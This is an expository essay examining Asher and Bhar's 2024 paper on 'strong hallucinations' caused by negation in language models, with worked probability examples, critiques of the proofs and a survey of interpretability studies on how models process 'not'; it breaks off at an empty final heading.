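# Asher and Bhar on negation and "strong hallucinations" in language models

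## What is a strong hallucination, and why would negation cause one?

A strong hallucination is an answer from a language model that could not be true under any circumstances. Sentences containing "not" are a good way to find one. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from around 2019, complete "A teacher is most likely teaching at a ..." with "school". They also complete "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a ..." with "school". The two completed sentences contradict each other, so a reader can tell that one of them is wrong without knowing anything about teachers.

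Asher and Bhar (2024) introduced the term and reported the example in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*. They attribute the example to the large versions of both models in the main text but to a smaller BERT in the appendix, a discrepancy that doesn't matter here. The paper appeared in August 2024 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which accompanies the association's annual conference. Nicholas Asher has a doctorate in philosophy and taught philosophy and linguistics at the University of Texas at Austin until 2006. He is now an emeritus research director at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, where Swarnadeep Bhar worked with him as a doctoral student.

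Asher and Bhar argue that the problem is that a language model assigns probabilities to strings of words rather than to their meanings, which are what logic is about.

### Strings and propositions

A language model takes a context C, the text so far, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1, so the words compete: one can only gain what others lose. To get the probability of a longer string, the model multiplies:

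μ(w₁ w₂ w₃ | C) = μ(w₁ | C) × μ(w₂ | C, w₁) × μ(w₃ | C, w₁, w₂)

Here μ is the model's distribution over strings. As an invented example, suppose "It" has probability .2 as the next word, "is" has probability .5 after "It", and "raining" has probability .1 after "It is". Then "It is raining" has probability .2 × .5 × .1 = .01.

Producing text also requires a decoding method, which uses the probabilities to choose words. The simplest is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at every step, as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues explain in *Text Generation* (2024). Beam search keeps several promising strings going at once, and sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities. BERT sees the text on both sides of a blank, but it also assigns a probability to each word that might go there. The lecture slides in Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) describe today's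 large models in the same terms.

A proposition is the meaning of a sentence, which linguists usually represent as the set of possible states of the world in which the sentence is true. "It is raining" and "Rain is falling" are different strings that express the same proposition, because no state of the world makes one true and the other false. A language model will still give them different probabilities, which is fine for predicting what people write. If few sentences start with "Rain", for example, the probability of the second string might be .01 × .2 × .3 = .0006, about a seventeenth of the first string's.

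Probabilities of propositions must obey stricter rules to be coherent. A sentence true in every possible state, such as "It is raining or it is not raining", has probability 1, and a contradiction has probability 0. Sentences true in exactly the same states have the same probability, and a sentence is at least as probable as any sentence it follows from.

The rule for "not" comes straight out of the sets. The proposition that it is not raining contains exactly the states that the proposition that it is raining leaves out. Every state falls on one side or the other and none falls on both, so the two probabilities share out the whole of 1:

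P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ)

where φ is any sentence and ¬φ its negation. If rain has probability .3, no rain has probability .7. Nobody has to look out of the window a second time to work this out, or to have met the sentence "It is not raining" before.

Multiplying word probabilities does not enforce this rule. The model treats "not" as one more word in the context, and its forecast after "Birds can" is separate from its forecast after "Birds cannot". Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran fill-in-the-blank tests with such sentences and printed some of the log probabilities for BERT's large version. If the logarithms are natural ones, "fly" has a probability of about .61 after "Birds can" and about .74 after "Birds cannot". If "Birds cannot fly" simply denies "Birds can fly", then as degrees of belief these numbers should add up to 1, but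 they add up to 1.35. They are easier to understand as forecasts of text, since "fly" goes with "birds" and the model mostly ignores the negation. Later models also have trouble with negation, at least in the experiments of *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), where they got worse at detecting hallucinations when the text contained a negation.

Kassner and Schütze favoured a more ordinary explanation for the bird example, that negated sentences are much rarer than positive ones in training text. To test this, they trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus about 200 made-up subjects, with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences of the form "x is good" and "x is not bad". Balancing the corpus did not help much on its own, as the model got 90% right on sentences it had trained on but only 20% on new ones. After further training on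 sentences labelled "true" or "false", however, it classified new sentences perfectly.

A model can learn "not", at least in a toy world, when someone marks its answers as true or false. Asher and Bhar allow that models may have some grasp of negation in simple settings, but they locate the problem in the last step, where a distribution over strings determines the output. A true/false classifier avoids this problem because it has only two possible outputs, whose probabilities must sum to 1, as those of a proposition and its negation must. A model that chooses among all possible sentences divides the probability among all of them, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation need not sum to 1.

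### The definitions

People hallucinate, in the sense Asher and Bhar start from, when they sincerely affirm something false and have no reasonable grounds for it. For a language model they need a stand-in for sincere affirmation, and they use the decoding step:

f̂ affirms φ given C if φ = M{x ∈ X : μ(x | C)}

Here f̂ is the model, X is the set of strings that can be true or false, and M is the decoding method. The model affirms whatever its decoding method picks as the most plausible continuation. This is a weak sense of "affirm", since a model that writes a liar's lines in a play affirms the lies. With random sampling, a model can also affirm a sentence on one run and its negation on the next, even though its probabilities are unchanged.

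The definition of strong hallucination uses an objective distribution, P_w, which gives the probabilities that propositions would have if the world were in the possible state w.

f̂ strongly hallucinates that p if μ(p | E) ≠ P_w(p | E) for every possible P_w and w

E is the available evidence, which can be the prompt, an outside source, the training text, or the reasons the model gives when asked. A strong hallucination is a probability that would be wrong no matter what the world was like.

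"It is raining" can never be a strong hallucination by itself, whatever probability the model assigns it, because any number between 0 and 1 is the true chance of rain in some possible state. A single sentence can qualify only if logic fixes its probability in advance, either because the sentence is a logical truth or a contradiction, or because the evidence already settles it. Otherwise, several sentences have to be considered together. If a model gives rain .3 and no rain .4, each number is possible alone, but no possible objective distribution contains both. The formula contains only a single p, so it covers this last case only if it is read as a condition on the whole distribution, which is how Asher and Bhar go on to use it.

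For an ordinary hallucination, Asher and Bhar compare the model only with the actual world. The probabilities it assigns to p and to the evidence both differ significantly from the actual ones. Metheniti, Bhar and Asher (2025) give an example in their French-language survey, *Une revue sur les hallucinations des LLM*. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B credited the swimmer Léon Marchand with a silver medal in the 400m individual medley at the Tokyo Olympics, where he came sixth. This is a plain factual error, since Marchand could have won silver and a list of medallists is enough to correct the model.

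The older Llama-3 70B made a different kind of error on a puzzle about the weight of a package. It calculated 18 pounds, which is correct, then wrote that "we know" the weight is 42 pounds, and ended with 21. These answers contradict each other, so a reader can spot the mistake without weighing the package. The survey classes this as a logical inconsistency, the same group in which it puts strong hallucinations.

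The formal definition is much stricter than these examples suggest. An ordinary hallucination requires a *significant* difference between two probabilities, while a strong one requires only that they differ (≠). A model that gave some contradiction a probability of .001 instead of 0 would be strongly hallucinating under this definition, though it might never output the contradiction. Asher and Bhar point out in an appendix that a model's probabilities can be incoherent without leading it to affirm a contradiction. The term therefore covers both incoherent probabilities and incoherent text, but their proof that strong hallucinations are inevitable is about the probabilities.

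### An incoherent answer from Llama 2

The paper's example of incoherent text comes from Llama-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The task is natural language inference (NLI), in which the model reads a context C and a hypothesis h and classifies the relation between them. One context describes a young woman with tattoos chaining up her bicycle, with a guitar on her back. The hypothesis that a woman with tattoos chains up her bike follows from this context, so the right label is "entailment". The hypothesis that no woman with tattoos does so is a "contradiction". The hypothesis that she is late for a concert would be "neutral", since the context leaves it open.

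Asher and Bhar found that Llama 2 did best when it reasoned step by step (chain of thought), answering two yes/no questions before choosing a label. In the exchange they print, the model answers both questions correctly. It also has an if–then rule that links the answers to a label. The rule requires "entailment" for these two answers, but the model answers "neutral".

With *a* and *b* standing for the two answers, the reasoning contains *a*, *b*, "if *a* and *b*, then entailment", and "neutral". No possible state of the world makes all four true. If *a* and *b* are true, the rule makes "entailment" true as well, but "neutral" implies that "entailment" is false, because the labels exclude one another.

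The model's answer is also a strong hallucination under the definition. Let the evidence E be *a*, *b* and the rule. Given E, every possible objective distribution assigns probability 1 to "entailment" and 0 to "neutral", but the model affirmed "neutral". This holds whatever C and h were about.

In this case, the negation is in the labels. C entails h when there is no situation in which C is true and h is not, so a model that assigns these labels has to handle negation even if neither sentence contains the word "not".

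One exchange is weak evidence for a claim about language models in general. Llama-2 7B was the smallest model in its family, and it may just have failed to follow its instructions. Asher and Bhar report that about 12% of the reasoning chains were incorrect (about 10% in their remarks on the paper's limitations). The correct chains came from the same model and the same kind of distribution over strings. Incoherent probabilities may well make contradictions possible, but we can't tell from them how often to expect one.

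### Where the standard comes from

Asher and Bhar measure language models against formal semantics, an approach to meaning that goes back to the logician Richard Montague (1930–1971). Its central principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011), is that a sentence gets its meaning from the meanings of its parts and the way grammar combines them. On this view, "school" helps to describe a situation, while "not" is an operation that takes a proposition, which is a set of possible states, and returns all the states outside it. "And" takes the overlap of two such sets, and "or" combines them. The coherence rules for probabilities rest on these operations, so from a semanticist's point of view, a system that treats "not" as it treats "school" leaves out the essential part of what "not" means.

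Asher and Bhar had already applied this standard to the word "every". In *Limits for learning with Language Models* (2023), they and their colleagues imagined an endless list of objects, each of them blue or not, and asked whether a model could learn which lists fit "Every object is blue". One red object shows that a list doesn't fit, but no finite run of blue ones can show that it does. They proved that, under certain assumptions about learning, a model can learn at most those conditions that a finite beginning of the list always settles. They express this by saying that models cannot get "beyond the first level of the Borel hierarchy", a mathematical ranking of sets of endless sequences by complexity. Models then cannot learn entailment or consistency either, because formal semantics defines both over all possible situations, of which there are infinitely many. The result depends heavily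 on the assumptions. A model counts as having learned "every" only if the lists that fit keep a probability above some fixed threshold, and since string probabilities shrink with each added word, a long enough list will drop below it. A model could fail that test and still answer "no" whenever someone shows it a list with a red object in it. RoBERTa's large version failed at this too, giving the wrong answer for every such list of five or more objects. Asher and his colleagues say they do not know whether their results would hold under other assumptions about learning.

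## Must every language model have strong hallucinations?

Asher and Bhar say yes. Their Proposition 1 covers any model that spreads its probability over individual strings and takes its output from that distribution, as BERT, Llama and ChatGPT do. The proof has two parts, and either would be enough on its own.

### Proposition 1

Part (i) takes a sentence φ and its negation ¬φ, and supposes that some other string has any probability at all. The whole distribution adds up to 1, so

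μ(φ) + μ(¬φ) < 1

If a language model assigns a probability of .3 to "It rained", .2 to "It did not rain" and a total of .5 to all other strings, the probabilities of the first two add up to .5. The objective probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1 in every possible state of the world, so no state matches the model's probabilities.

The supposition about other strings is safe. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the usual formula for turning a model's raw scores into probabilities, which raises *e* to the power of each word's score and divides the result by the sum of those powers for all words. Powers of *e* are always positive, so even an absurd word gets a probability above zero.

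Part (ii) is about logical truths. "It is not both raining and not raining" should have probability 1, and so should "It is not both snowing and not snowing". These are different strings that share a total probability of 1, so at most one of them can have probability 1. The same goes for valid steps in an argument. "It is raining" entails both "It is raining or snowing" and "It is raining or windy". Each conclusion has probability 1 given the premise, but a model can't assign probability 1 to both as the next sentence.

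Asher and Bhar's own version of this last step has a slip. They argue that if one valid step has probability 1, a longer string that adds another step to it must have probability 0. But by the multiplication rule, both could have probability 1 if the model were certain of each step in turn. Comparing two different next steps, as above, repairs the proof.

### Is a probability of saying something a degree of belief?

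The arithmetic is right, but it is less clear that these numbers show a fault in the model. The .3 for "It rained" is the probability that those words come next. The .5 for everything else covers "The match was cancelled", "Hello" and so on. These probabilities are coherent as a forecast of text, and they are compatible with any chance of rain. The proof works only if the .3 is the model's degree of belief that it rained.

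Even then, part (i) requires reading the definition more loosely, as a condition on the whole distribution, because .3 and .2 are each possible on their own. Part (ii) doesn't require this looser reading, because it concerns single logical truths.

Proposition 1 also fails to explain the mistakes that motivated it. BERT's probabilities for "fly" after "Birds can" and after "Birds cannot" come from separate distributions and added up to more than 1, whereas part (i) predicts a sum below 1. The proposition also holds for a model that uses "not" perfectly, so it would still have applied if BERT had completed "Birds cannot" with "talk".

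An example in Asher and Bhar's appendix shows that a model's probabilities can be incoherent even when its text is not. The language in the example has only four strings: p, ¬p, an unrelated q, and "p or ¬p". The model gives p and q a probability of ¼ each and ¬p a probability of 0, which leaves ½ for "p or ¬p". This is incoherent because "p or ¬p" should have a probability of 1, but Asher and Bhar grant that the model won't affirm a contradiction. With greedy decoding, it affirms "p or ¬p", the only one of the four strings that must be true.

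Asher and Bhar would reply that the model draws its outputs from μ, so μ determines what it asserts. This is a fair point when μ ranks a contradiction first. But greedy decoding depends only on which string ranks highest, and sampling depends only on the relative values μ assigns to strings, so a sum below 1 harms neither. In an earlier version of the paper, they also concede that a yes/no task falls outside the proposition's assumptions.

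Keeling and Street looked for a rule to turn output probabilities into credences, or degrees of belief. The simplest candidate is the probability of "Yes" after a question such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" This leaves out other ways of saying yes, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Even with those included, the probabilities of the yes and no answers don't add up to 1, because some probability still goes to words like "triangle" and "Basingstoke". This is the same observation as part (i), but Keeling and Street conclude from it that the number isn't a credence, whereas Asher and Bhar conclude that the model is incoherent.

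One could divide by the total for yes and no, which gets rid of "triangle". Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, define credence this way:

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

A model that answers "yes" with probability .3 and "no" with .2 then has a credence of .6. Keeling and Street reject this rule because it ignores answers such as "probably" and "unsure", and because rewording the question changes the result. Hofweber and colleagues leave such answers out on purpose, treating them as the model's comments on its own confidence, which one can compare with its credence.

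On their definition, the credence in ¬p comes from asking a separate question, so nothing guarantees that it and the credence in p add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues think that the two ought to, at least in models fine-tuned for truthfulness. The requirement doesn't apply to a model trained only to predict text, since the texts contradict one another. Their argument comes from the philosopher James Joyce and measures error by the squared distance between credences and the truth. Suppose a model believes to degree .3 that it rained and to degree .2 that it didn't. Its error is .7² + .2² = .53 if it rained and .3² + .8² = .73 if it didn't. With credences of .55 and .45, the errors would be .405 and .605, which are lower in both cases. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whether or not p is true. This seems the best reason to want what Asher and Bhar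 want, but it applies only to credences.

Credences of this kind can be close to coherent. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, measured them from the first word of small open models' answers. On English true/false questions, the median violation corresponds to the probabilities of a sentence and its negation having a sum that misses 1 by about .33 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, .002 for the 3-billion version and .21 for the 7-billion one. Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model to penalize incoherence and reward correct answers. On sentences it had not trained on, the median miss fell from about .47 to .003. The trained model still assigns probabilities to strings, so Proposition 1 applies to it. A coherent model can also be inaccurate. The 3- and 7-billion models were nearly certain of almost everything, and a model that gives every sentence 1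 and its negation 0 is coherent on this test even if it is always wrong.

### Consistent text from an incoherent distribution

A model could be incoherent in the sense of Proposition 1 and still never write an inconsistent text. A result by Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, makes it easy to construct one. They imagine a corpus by "uniformly truthful" speakers, who choose at random among the sentences they believe. In such a corpus, they prove, x entails y exactly when

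p(xy) = p(xx)

After saying x, in other words, a speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a third of speakers believe John has no cats, a third believe he has one and a third believe he has two. The language has three sentences, "John has no cat", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats", and each speaker says two sentences. Those who believe he has two cats can truthfully say either of the last two, and they toss a coin each time to choose. The others can truthfully say only one of the three, so they say it twice.

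| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| John has two cats. John has two cats. | 1/12 |
| John has two cats. John has a cat. | 1/12 |
| John has a cat. John has a cat. | 5/12 |
| John has a cat. John has two cats. | 1/12 |

We can infer from the probabilities of strings that having two cats entails having a cat, because the first two rows are equal. The reverse doesn't hold, since the last two rows differ.

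The first sentence of a text is "John has a cat" with probability 1/2 and "John has no cat" with probability 1/3. These probabilities add up to 5/6, so by Proposition 1, a model that learned this corpus perfectly would strongly hallucinate. But it would give the text "John has a cat. John has no cat." a probability of 0, and everything it wrote would be consistent.

Real writers are nothing like this, of course. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also prove a version for speakers who weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it:

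p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Here $ marks the end of a text. The right side compares how likely a speaker is to add y with how likely they are to stop, when y is already established. If the left side is the same, y adds nothing to x either, so x entails y. They estimate that applying the test by counting sentences would take a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences and 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones, so in practice the test has to rely on a model's estimates.

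Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried this with models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On four general datasets the test detected entailment well above chance, but entailed sentences were more probable than the others, the opposite of what the theory predicted. One likely reason is that people repeat themselves. In samples from six kinds of text, between .24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, compared with perhaps .001% for speakers who avoid redundancy. For "and" and "or", the test worked better in the direction the theory predicted. String probabilities evidently carry some information about logic, but extracting it takes more than treating μ(x) as the probability that x is true.

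### Betting against a language model

Asher and Bhar also argue from Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee one side a loss whatever happens. Suppose the model sells two tickets, one for 30 cents that pays $1 if it rained and one for 20 cents that pays $1 if it didn't. A bookmaker who buys both spends 50 cents and is certain to collect $1. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, explain Bruno de Finetti's theorem that, for a finite set of events, such a sure profit is possible exactly when the prices fit no probability distribution.

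The argument has the same weak point as the proof. The model loses money only if it uses μ to price tickets on the weather. If the tickets paid out when a sentence came next in the text, .3 and .2 would be fair prices and the bookmaker would have no sure profit.

As evidence, Asher and Bhar print a conversation in which they offer bets to ChatGPT-3.5. They tell it that "not humid" has a probability of .6, "dry and sunny" .88 and "humid" .4. They let it choose between winning $10 if "not humid" is true and $20 if it is false. ChatGPT correctly picks the $20 bet, which has an expected value of .4 × $20 = $8, compared with .6 × $10 = $6 for the other. They then suggest that "not humid" and "dry and sunny" are logically equivalent, and ChatGPT agrees. The two statements aren't equivalent, because a dry day can be cloudy. If dry means not humid, "dry and sunny" can't be more probable than "not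 humid", so the probabilities they gave ChatGPT are incoherent.

ChatGPT mistakenly gives the two bets the same expected value and changes the probability of "humid" from .4 to .6. But it never accepts a set of bets that must lose, and the probabilities came from the prompt, so we can learn very little about μ from the conversation.

Andrews and Sarkar ran a much better test. They showed 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. A computer then searched for the most profitable Dutch book. In one case a model assigned probabilities of .4000 and .3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but .8167 to the two combined. Buying a bet on each range and selling a bet on the combined range guaranteed a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

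The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. All 15 models produce text from distributions over strings, so this can't explain a hundredfold difference. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

Dragonevskiy has an impossibility proof that may get closer to this kind of failure. Suppose two authors with different styles each write half of a corpus, and the first asserts φ while the second denies it. A perfect predictor of this corpus might put the probability of φ at .7 when a question is in the first author's style and at .3 when it is in the second's. Someone who can choose the wording could buy a bet on φ at .3 and sell it at .7. Within each style the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to 1, so this doesn't depend on other strings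 receiving some of the probability.

One can object that style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of wording is no evidence about φ. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) is more cautious about a related case. It recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role, because it isn't clear that probabilities should agree across roles.

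### Long chains of reasoning

Asher and Bhar argue in their Proposition 2 that a model must go wrong if it reasons for long enough. They assume that at every step the model gives the correct continuation more probability than any single wrong one, but still gives some probability to the wrong ones. An objective distribution would give each valid step probability 1. Because the model gives it less, the probability of the whole correct chain shrinks as the chain gets longer. They conclude that a wrong continuation is almost sure to become more probable than the correct one eventually.

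The last step of the argument doesn't follow. Suppose the correct step in a chain always has probability .6 and each of four wrong ones has .1. After ten steps, the correct chain has a probability of only .6¹⁰, or about .006. But the correct step is still more probable than any wrong one, so greedy decoding picks it every time, however long the chain gets.

A chain can also become improbable without any risk of error. If there are always two valid next steps and the model chooses between them at random, a particular chain of 20 steps has a probability of about one in a million, even though every chain the model could write is valid.

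Asher and Bhar have a better case when the model samples randomly. If each step carries a fixed, independent 1% risk of error, the model has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake, and it is bound to make one eventually. But that conclusion fails if the risk falls quickly enough. If the risk at step k were 1/(k+1)², the chance of having made no mistakes would stay above one half however many steps the model took. There is no particular reason to expect a model's risk of error to fall like that, but Proposition 2 doesn't rule it out.

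Coherent probabilities wouldn't make long arguments safe either when the premises are uncertain. Dragonevskiy, extending an older result by Ernest Adams, proves a bound on how much doubt can build up. If a coherent reasoner uses one new premise at each of 100 steps and believes each to degree .999, its doubt about the conclusion can grow by as much as .1. The advantage of coherence is that the final credence reflects this doubt, whereas a model that samples text can make a mistake at step 12 and still state its conclusion with full confidence.

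Length and incoherence don't always go together in practice, either. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested probability judgments by seven frontier models and found that persistent incoherence was unrelated to the length of the reasoning.

Checking changes the calculation much more. If a checker catches every wrong step and the model retries that step, a model with a 1% error rate needs about 101 attempts on average to complete 100 valid steps. This is consistent with a claim about sampling alone, since a checker can reject steps sampled from μ.

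An unnoticed error can spoil a finished argument. Correcting it may require changing one character or writing a new proof, depending on how much of the argument relied on it.

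## How does their treatment of negation differ from what a model already does?

Asher and Bhar trace the trouble with "not" to attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different words. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and attention computes a new list for word j from a weighted sum over the words in the context:

z_j = Σₖ α_jk W xₖ

Here xₖ is the list for word k, α_jk is word k's weight, and W is a table of learned numbers shared by every word. Asher and Bhar write that, given this formula, "all tokens play a similar though perhaps task dependent role". "Not" is one more term in the sum, whereas in formal semantics it is an operation on the other parts of the sentence.

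### What models do with "not"

Adding up contributions works well for some prompts. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the word "country" makes the names of countries more likely and "Colosseum" makes anything Italian more likely, so the model answers "Italy". But "not" doesn't make any particular answer more likely, so adding it to "amphibian" can't turn "frog" into "dog". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this point too, and investigates what models do instead. A model has dozens of layers, and each includes both attention and a step that transforms the numbers for each word non-linearly. Once attention has mixed "not" into the numbers for "amphibian", later steps can respond to the combination differently than they would to either word alone.

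Asher and Bhar's measurements suggest that BERT's formula doesn't prevent it from distinguishing a sentence from its negation. BERT's representations of contexts such as "There was a red car" and "There was no red car" had a cosine similarity between .986 and 1, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Further training on ordinary question answering lowered this to between .34 and .38 for BERT's large version, without changing the formula.

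Zhou and colleagues tested six open models of about seven billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair they compared the model's scores for two answers, here "frog" and "dog". The models scored the right answer higher for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Yet in 95–98% of the pairs, "not" shifted the relative scores in the right direction. For example, a model that gave "frog" 20 times the probability of "dog" after "indeed", but only twice the probability after "not", would have responded to the negation and still got the answer wrong.

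In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, information about "not" reaches the end of the negated phrase by about layer 4. Around layer 14, attention passes a representation of the whole phrase "not Y" to the position where the model predicts the next word. When Zhou and colleagues translated these representations into words, they found "solid" for "not a gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". A second language model judged that at least one word was related to "not Y" for over 80% of the prompts. This test is lenient, because the judge saw the top ten words from each of nine layers and was told to accept "Remaining" as evidence of "not biodegradable". But the matches peak at layer 14, and accuracy drops sharply when attention around that layer is turned off, so the model does seem to use the representation.

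Later attention layers then push the answer back towards "frog". When Zhou and colleagues disabled these layers by letting each word attend only to itself and to the marker that opens the text, accuracy on negated prompts rose, but only to 64–69%. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts, which slightly inflates the result.

These findings support Asher and Bhar's view that models may have some grasp of negation that doesn't determine the output, but weaken their claim that "not" is just one more ingredient, since the models build a representation of "not Y" with the ordinary attention formula. The findings also suggest a different cause for the wrong answers. Disabling a model's late attention raises its accuracy on the negated prompts by up to 21 percentage points, even though the model still produces a distribution over strings and Proposition 1 therefore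 still applies to it.

The claim may fit small, old models better. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-2 Small, from 2019, relied on which words were present and scored close to chance on logical tasks. The much larger Gemma-2-27B had internal features that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-" alike. However, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced some of GPT-2 Small's sensitivity to negation to a few attention units in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these units barely changed the average score on sentences from an outside dataset, though, and the small change went in the opposite direction from before.

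A model can have a mechanism for negation that isn't logical. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, as the prompt changed from "What is the capital of Spain?" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". They found that "not" shifts the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The shift weakens the retrieval of "Madrid", strengthens the general category of cities, and promotes a default city such as "Paris". This default tends to stay the same when the original answer changes, so the model may promote the answer it should exclude.

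The suppression can also be too weak. Yoon and colleagues took cases in which Gemma had repeated its original answer and doubled the effect of negation on selected units. Gemma then repeated the answer in only 59% of those cases. Weak suppression may help explain the errors that remained when Zhou and colleagues disabled late attention. The models also repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. A rule that subtracts the original probability from 1 would do the opposite, making "not Madrid" less probable the more probable "Madrid" was.

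### Negation as a limit on what can follow

Asher and Bhar use that rule in their method, Λ (Lambda), which computes probabilities for negated sentences from the model's probabilities for sentences without negation. The idea comes from dynamic semantics, an approach that Hans Kamp and others have developed since the early 1980s, in which the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to the context. For example, "It is red" can follow "Mary owns a car" but not "Mary doesn't own a car", because then there is no car for "it" to refer to. On this view, a negated sentence is true if no way of extending the context makes the sentence being negated true.

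In dynamic semantics a continuation either fits the context or doesn't. Asher and Bhar give it a probability instead, and they call it admissible only if the probabilities satisfy four constraints. In slightly simplified notation:

1. A negated sentence gets the probability that the sentence itself leaves over: μ(¬b | C) = 1 − μ(b | C).
2. After a text has denied b, the probability of another sentence a is μ(a | ¬b) = μ(a)(1 − μ(b | a)) / (1 − μ(b)).
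3. If a guarantees b, then b is at least as probable as a in every context: if μ(b | a) = 1, then μ(a | C) ≤ μ(b | C).
4. Whatever the context already contains is certain: if C contains a, then μ(a | C) = 1.

Together these handle logical truths such as "It is not both raining and not raining". Once a text contains "It is raining", that sentence has probability 1, so "It is not raining" has probability 0. Their conjunction therefore has probability 0, and its negation has probability 1. The same reasoning works for any other sentence, so all logical truths of this form can have probability 1 at once, which is impossible for strings that compete for probability.

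The formula for a denial follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let a be "The match goes ahead" and b "It rains". Then

P(a | not b) = P(a and not b) / P(not b)

The match can go ahead in rain or in dry weather, so P(a and not b) = P(a) − P(a and b). The probability of a match in the rain is P(a) × P(b | a). Putting these in gives

P(a | not b) = P(a)(1 − P(b | a)) / (1 − P(b))

Suppose the probability of the match going ahead is .5, the probability of rain is .4, and the probability of rain given that the match goes ahead is .2. The probability of a match in the rain is then .5 × .2 = .1, so the probability of a match in dry weather is .5 − .1 = .4. The probability of dry weather is .6, so if it doesn't rain, the match goes ahead with probability .4 / .6, or about .67. An ordinary model would process "It doesn't rain" and make a fresh forecast, but Λ uses only the three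 probabilities of positive sentences on the right side of the formula.

### The capital of France

In Asher and Bhar's example, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" (.8), "Toulouse" (.15) or "Marseille" (.05). Λ subtracts each number from 1 to get the values for "The capital of France is not".

| City | "is" | "is not" | What "is not" leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | .8 | .2 | Toulouse or Marseille |
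| Toulouse | .15 | .85 | Paris or Marseille |
| Marseille | .05 | .95 | Paris or Toulouse |

The values for "is not" add up to 2, so they can't be the probabilities of three competing words. Asher and Bhar therefore reinterpret μ as a measure of sets of strings. The .95 for "not Marseille" measures all the continuations consistent with it, in which the capital is either Paris (.8) or Toulouse (.15). The Paris continuations also count towards "not Toulouse". Each city is consistent with two of the three negated sentences, so the total is 2. Propositions behave the same way, since a single state of the world can make many of them true.

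The method must still choose a word, and it now gives the highest value to the least likely completion. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, that completion would be absurd. "The capital of France is not an eggplant" is true, as Asher and Bhar point out, but hardly a relevant answer, because "not" normally contrasts one thing with a few alternatives. They therefore keep only the model's five most probable completions of the positive sentence and reverse their order. The answer is always the model's fifth choice. With BERT, for example, a teacher is "not most likely teaching at a hospital".

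The four constraints don't require this step, and the number five is arbitrary. The restriction plays roughly the same role as the units that strengthen the category of cities in the models Yoon and colleagues studied. Asher and Bhar accept that Λ can give high probabilities to irrelevant strings, and suggest that training on human feedback could teach a model which strings are relevant.

The fifth choice can also be too close in meaning to the first. RoBERTa completed "Warsaw is the most diverse ... in Poland" with "city", and under Λ it completed the negated sentence with "place". If Warsaw is the most diverse city in Poland, it is probably the most diverse place too.

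### Conditionals

Λ extends to "if" because logicians can define "if A then B" with "and" and "not":

if A then B = not (A and not B)

"If it rains, the match is off" then rules out only the combination of rain and a match. If a text contains this conditional and also says that it rains, any continuation that denies the match is off would produce that combination. Such a denial therefore gets probability 0, and "the match is off" gets probability 1. Logicians call this step, from "if A, then B" and A to B, modus ponens.

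This is the step that Llama 2 got wrong when it chose "neutral" although its rule required "entailment". Let A be its two yes/no answers together and B the label "entailment". The rule and A are both in the context, so Λ would give "entailment" a probability of 1. "Neutral" implies "not entailment", which would have probability 0, so by the third constraint "neutral" would also have probability 0.

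The rule also works with uncertain premises. If A has probability .9 and the conditional has probability .95, then "A and not B" has probability .05, so B must have probability at least .85.

Λ can do this only after something has recognised that the English text has the form "A, and if A then B". Asher and Bhar report that in preliminary experiments Llama was fairly good at translating short, simple texts into logical notation, but they leave applying Λ to multi-step reasoning for future work.

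"Not (A and not B)" also poorly matches how probable people find a conditional. Suppose rain tomorrow has a probability of .1, and the match would go ahead in the rain with probability .2. Rain without a match then has a probability of .1 × .8 = .08, so the definition gives "If it rains, the match will go ahead" a probability of .92, mostly because rain is unlikely. Most people would say .2. This isn't a problem in the Llama example, where A is certain, but it would matter in an argument from uncertain premises.

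### Where the starting values come from

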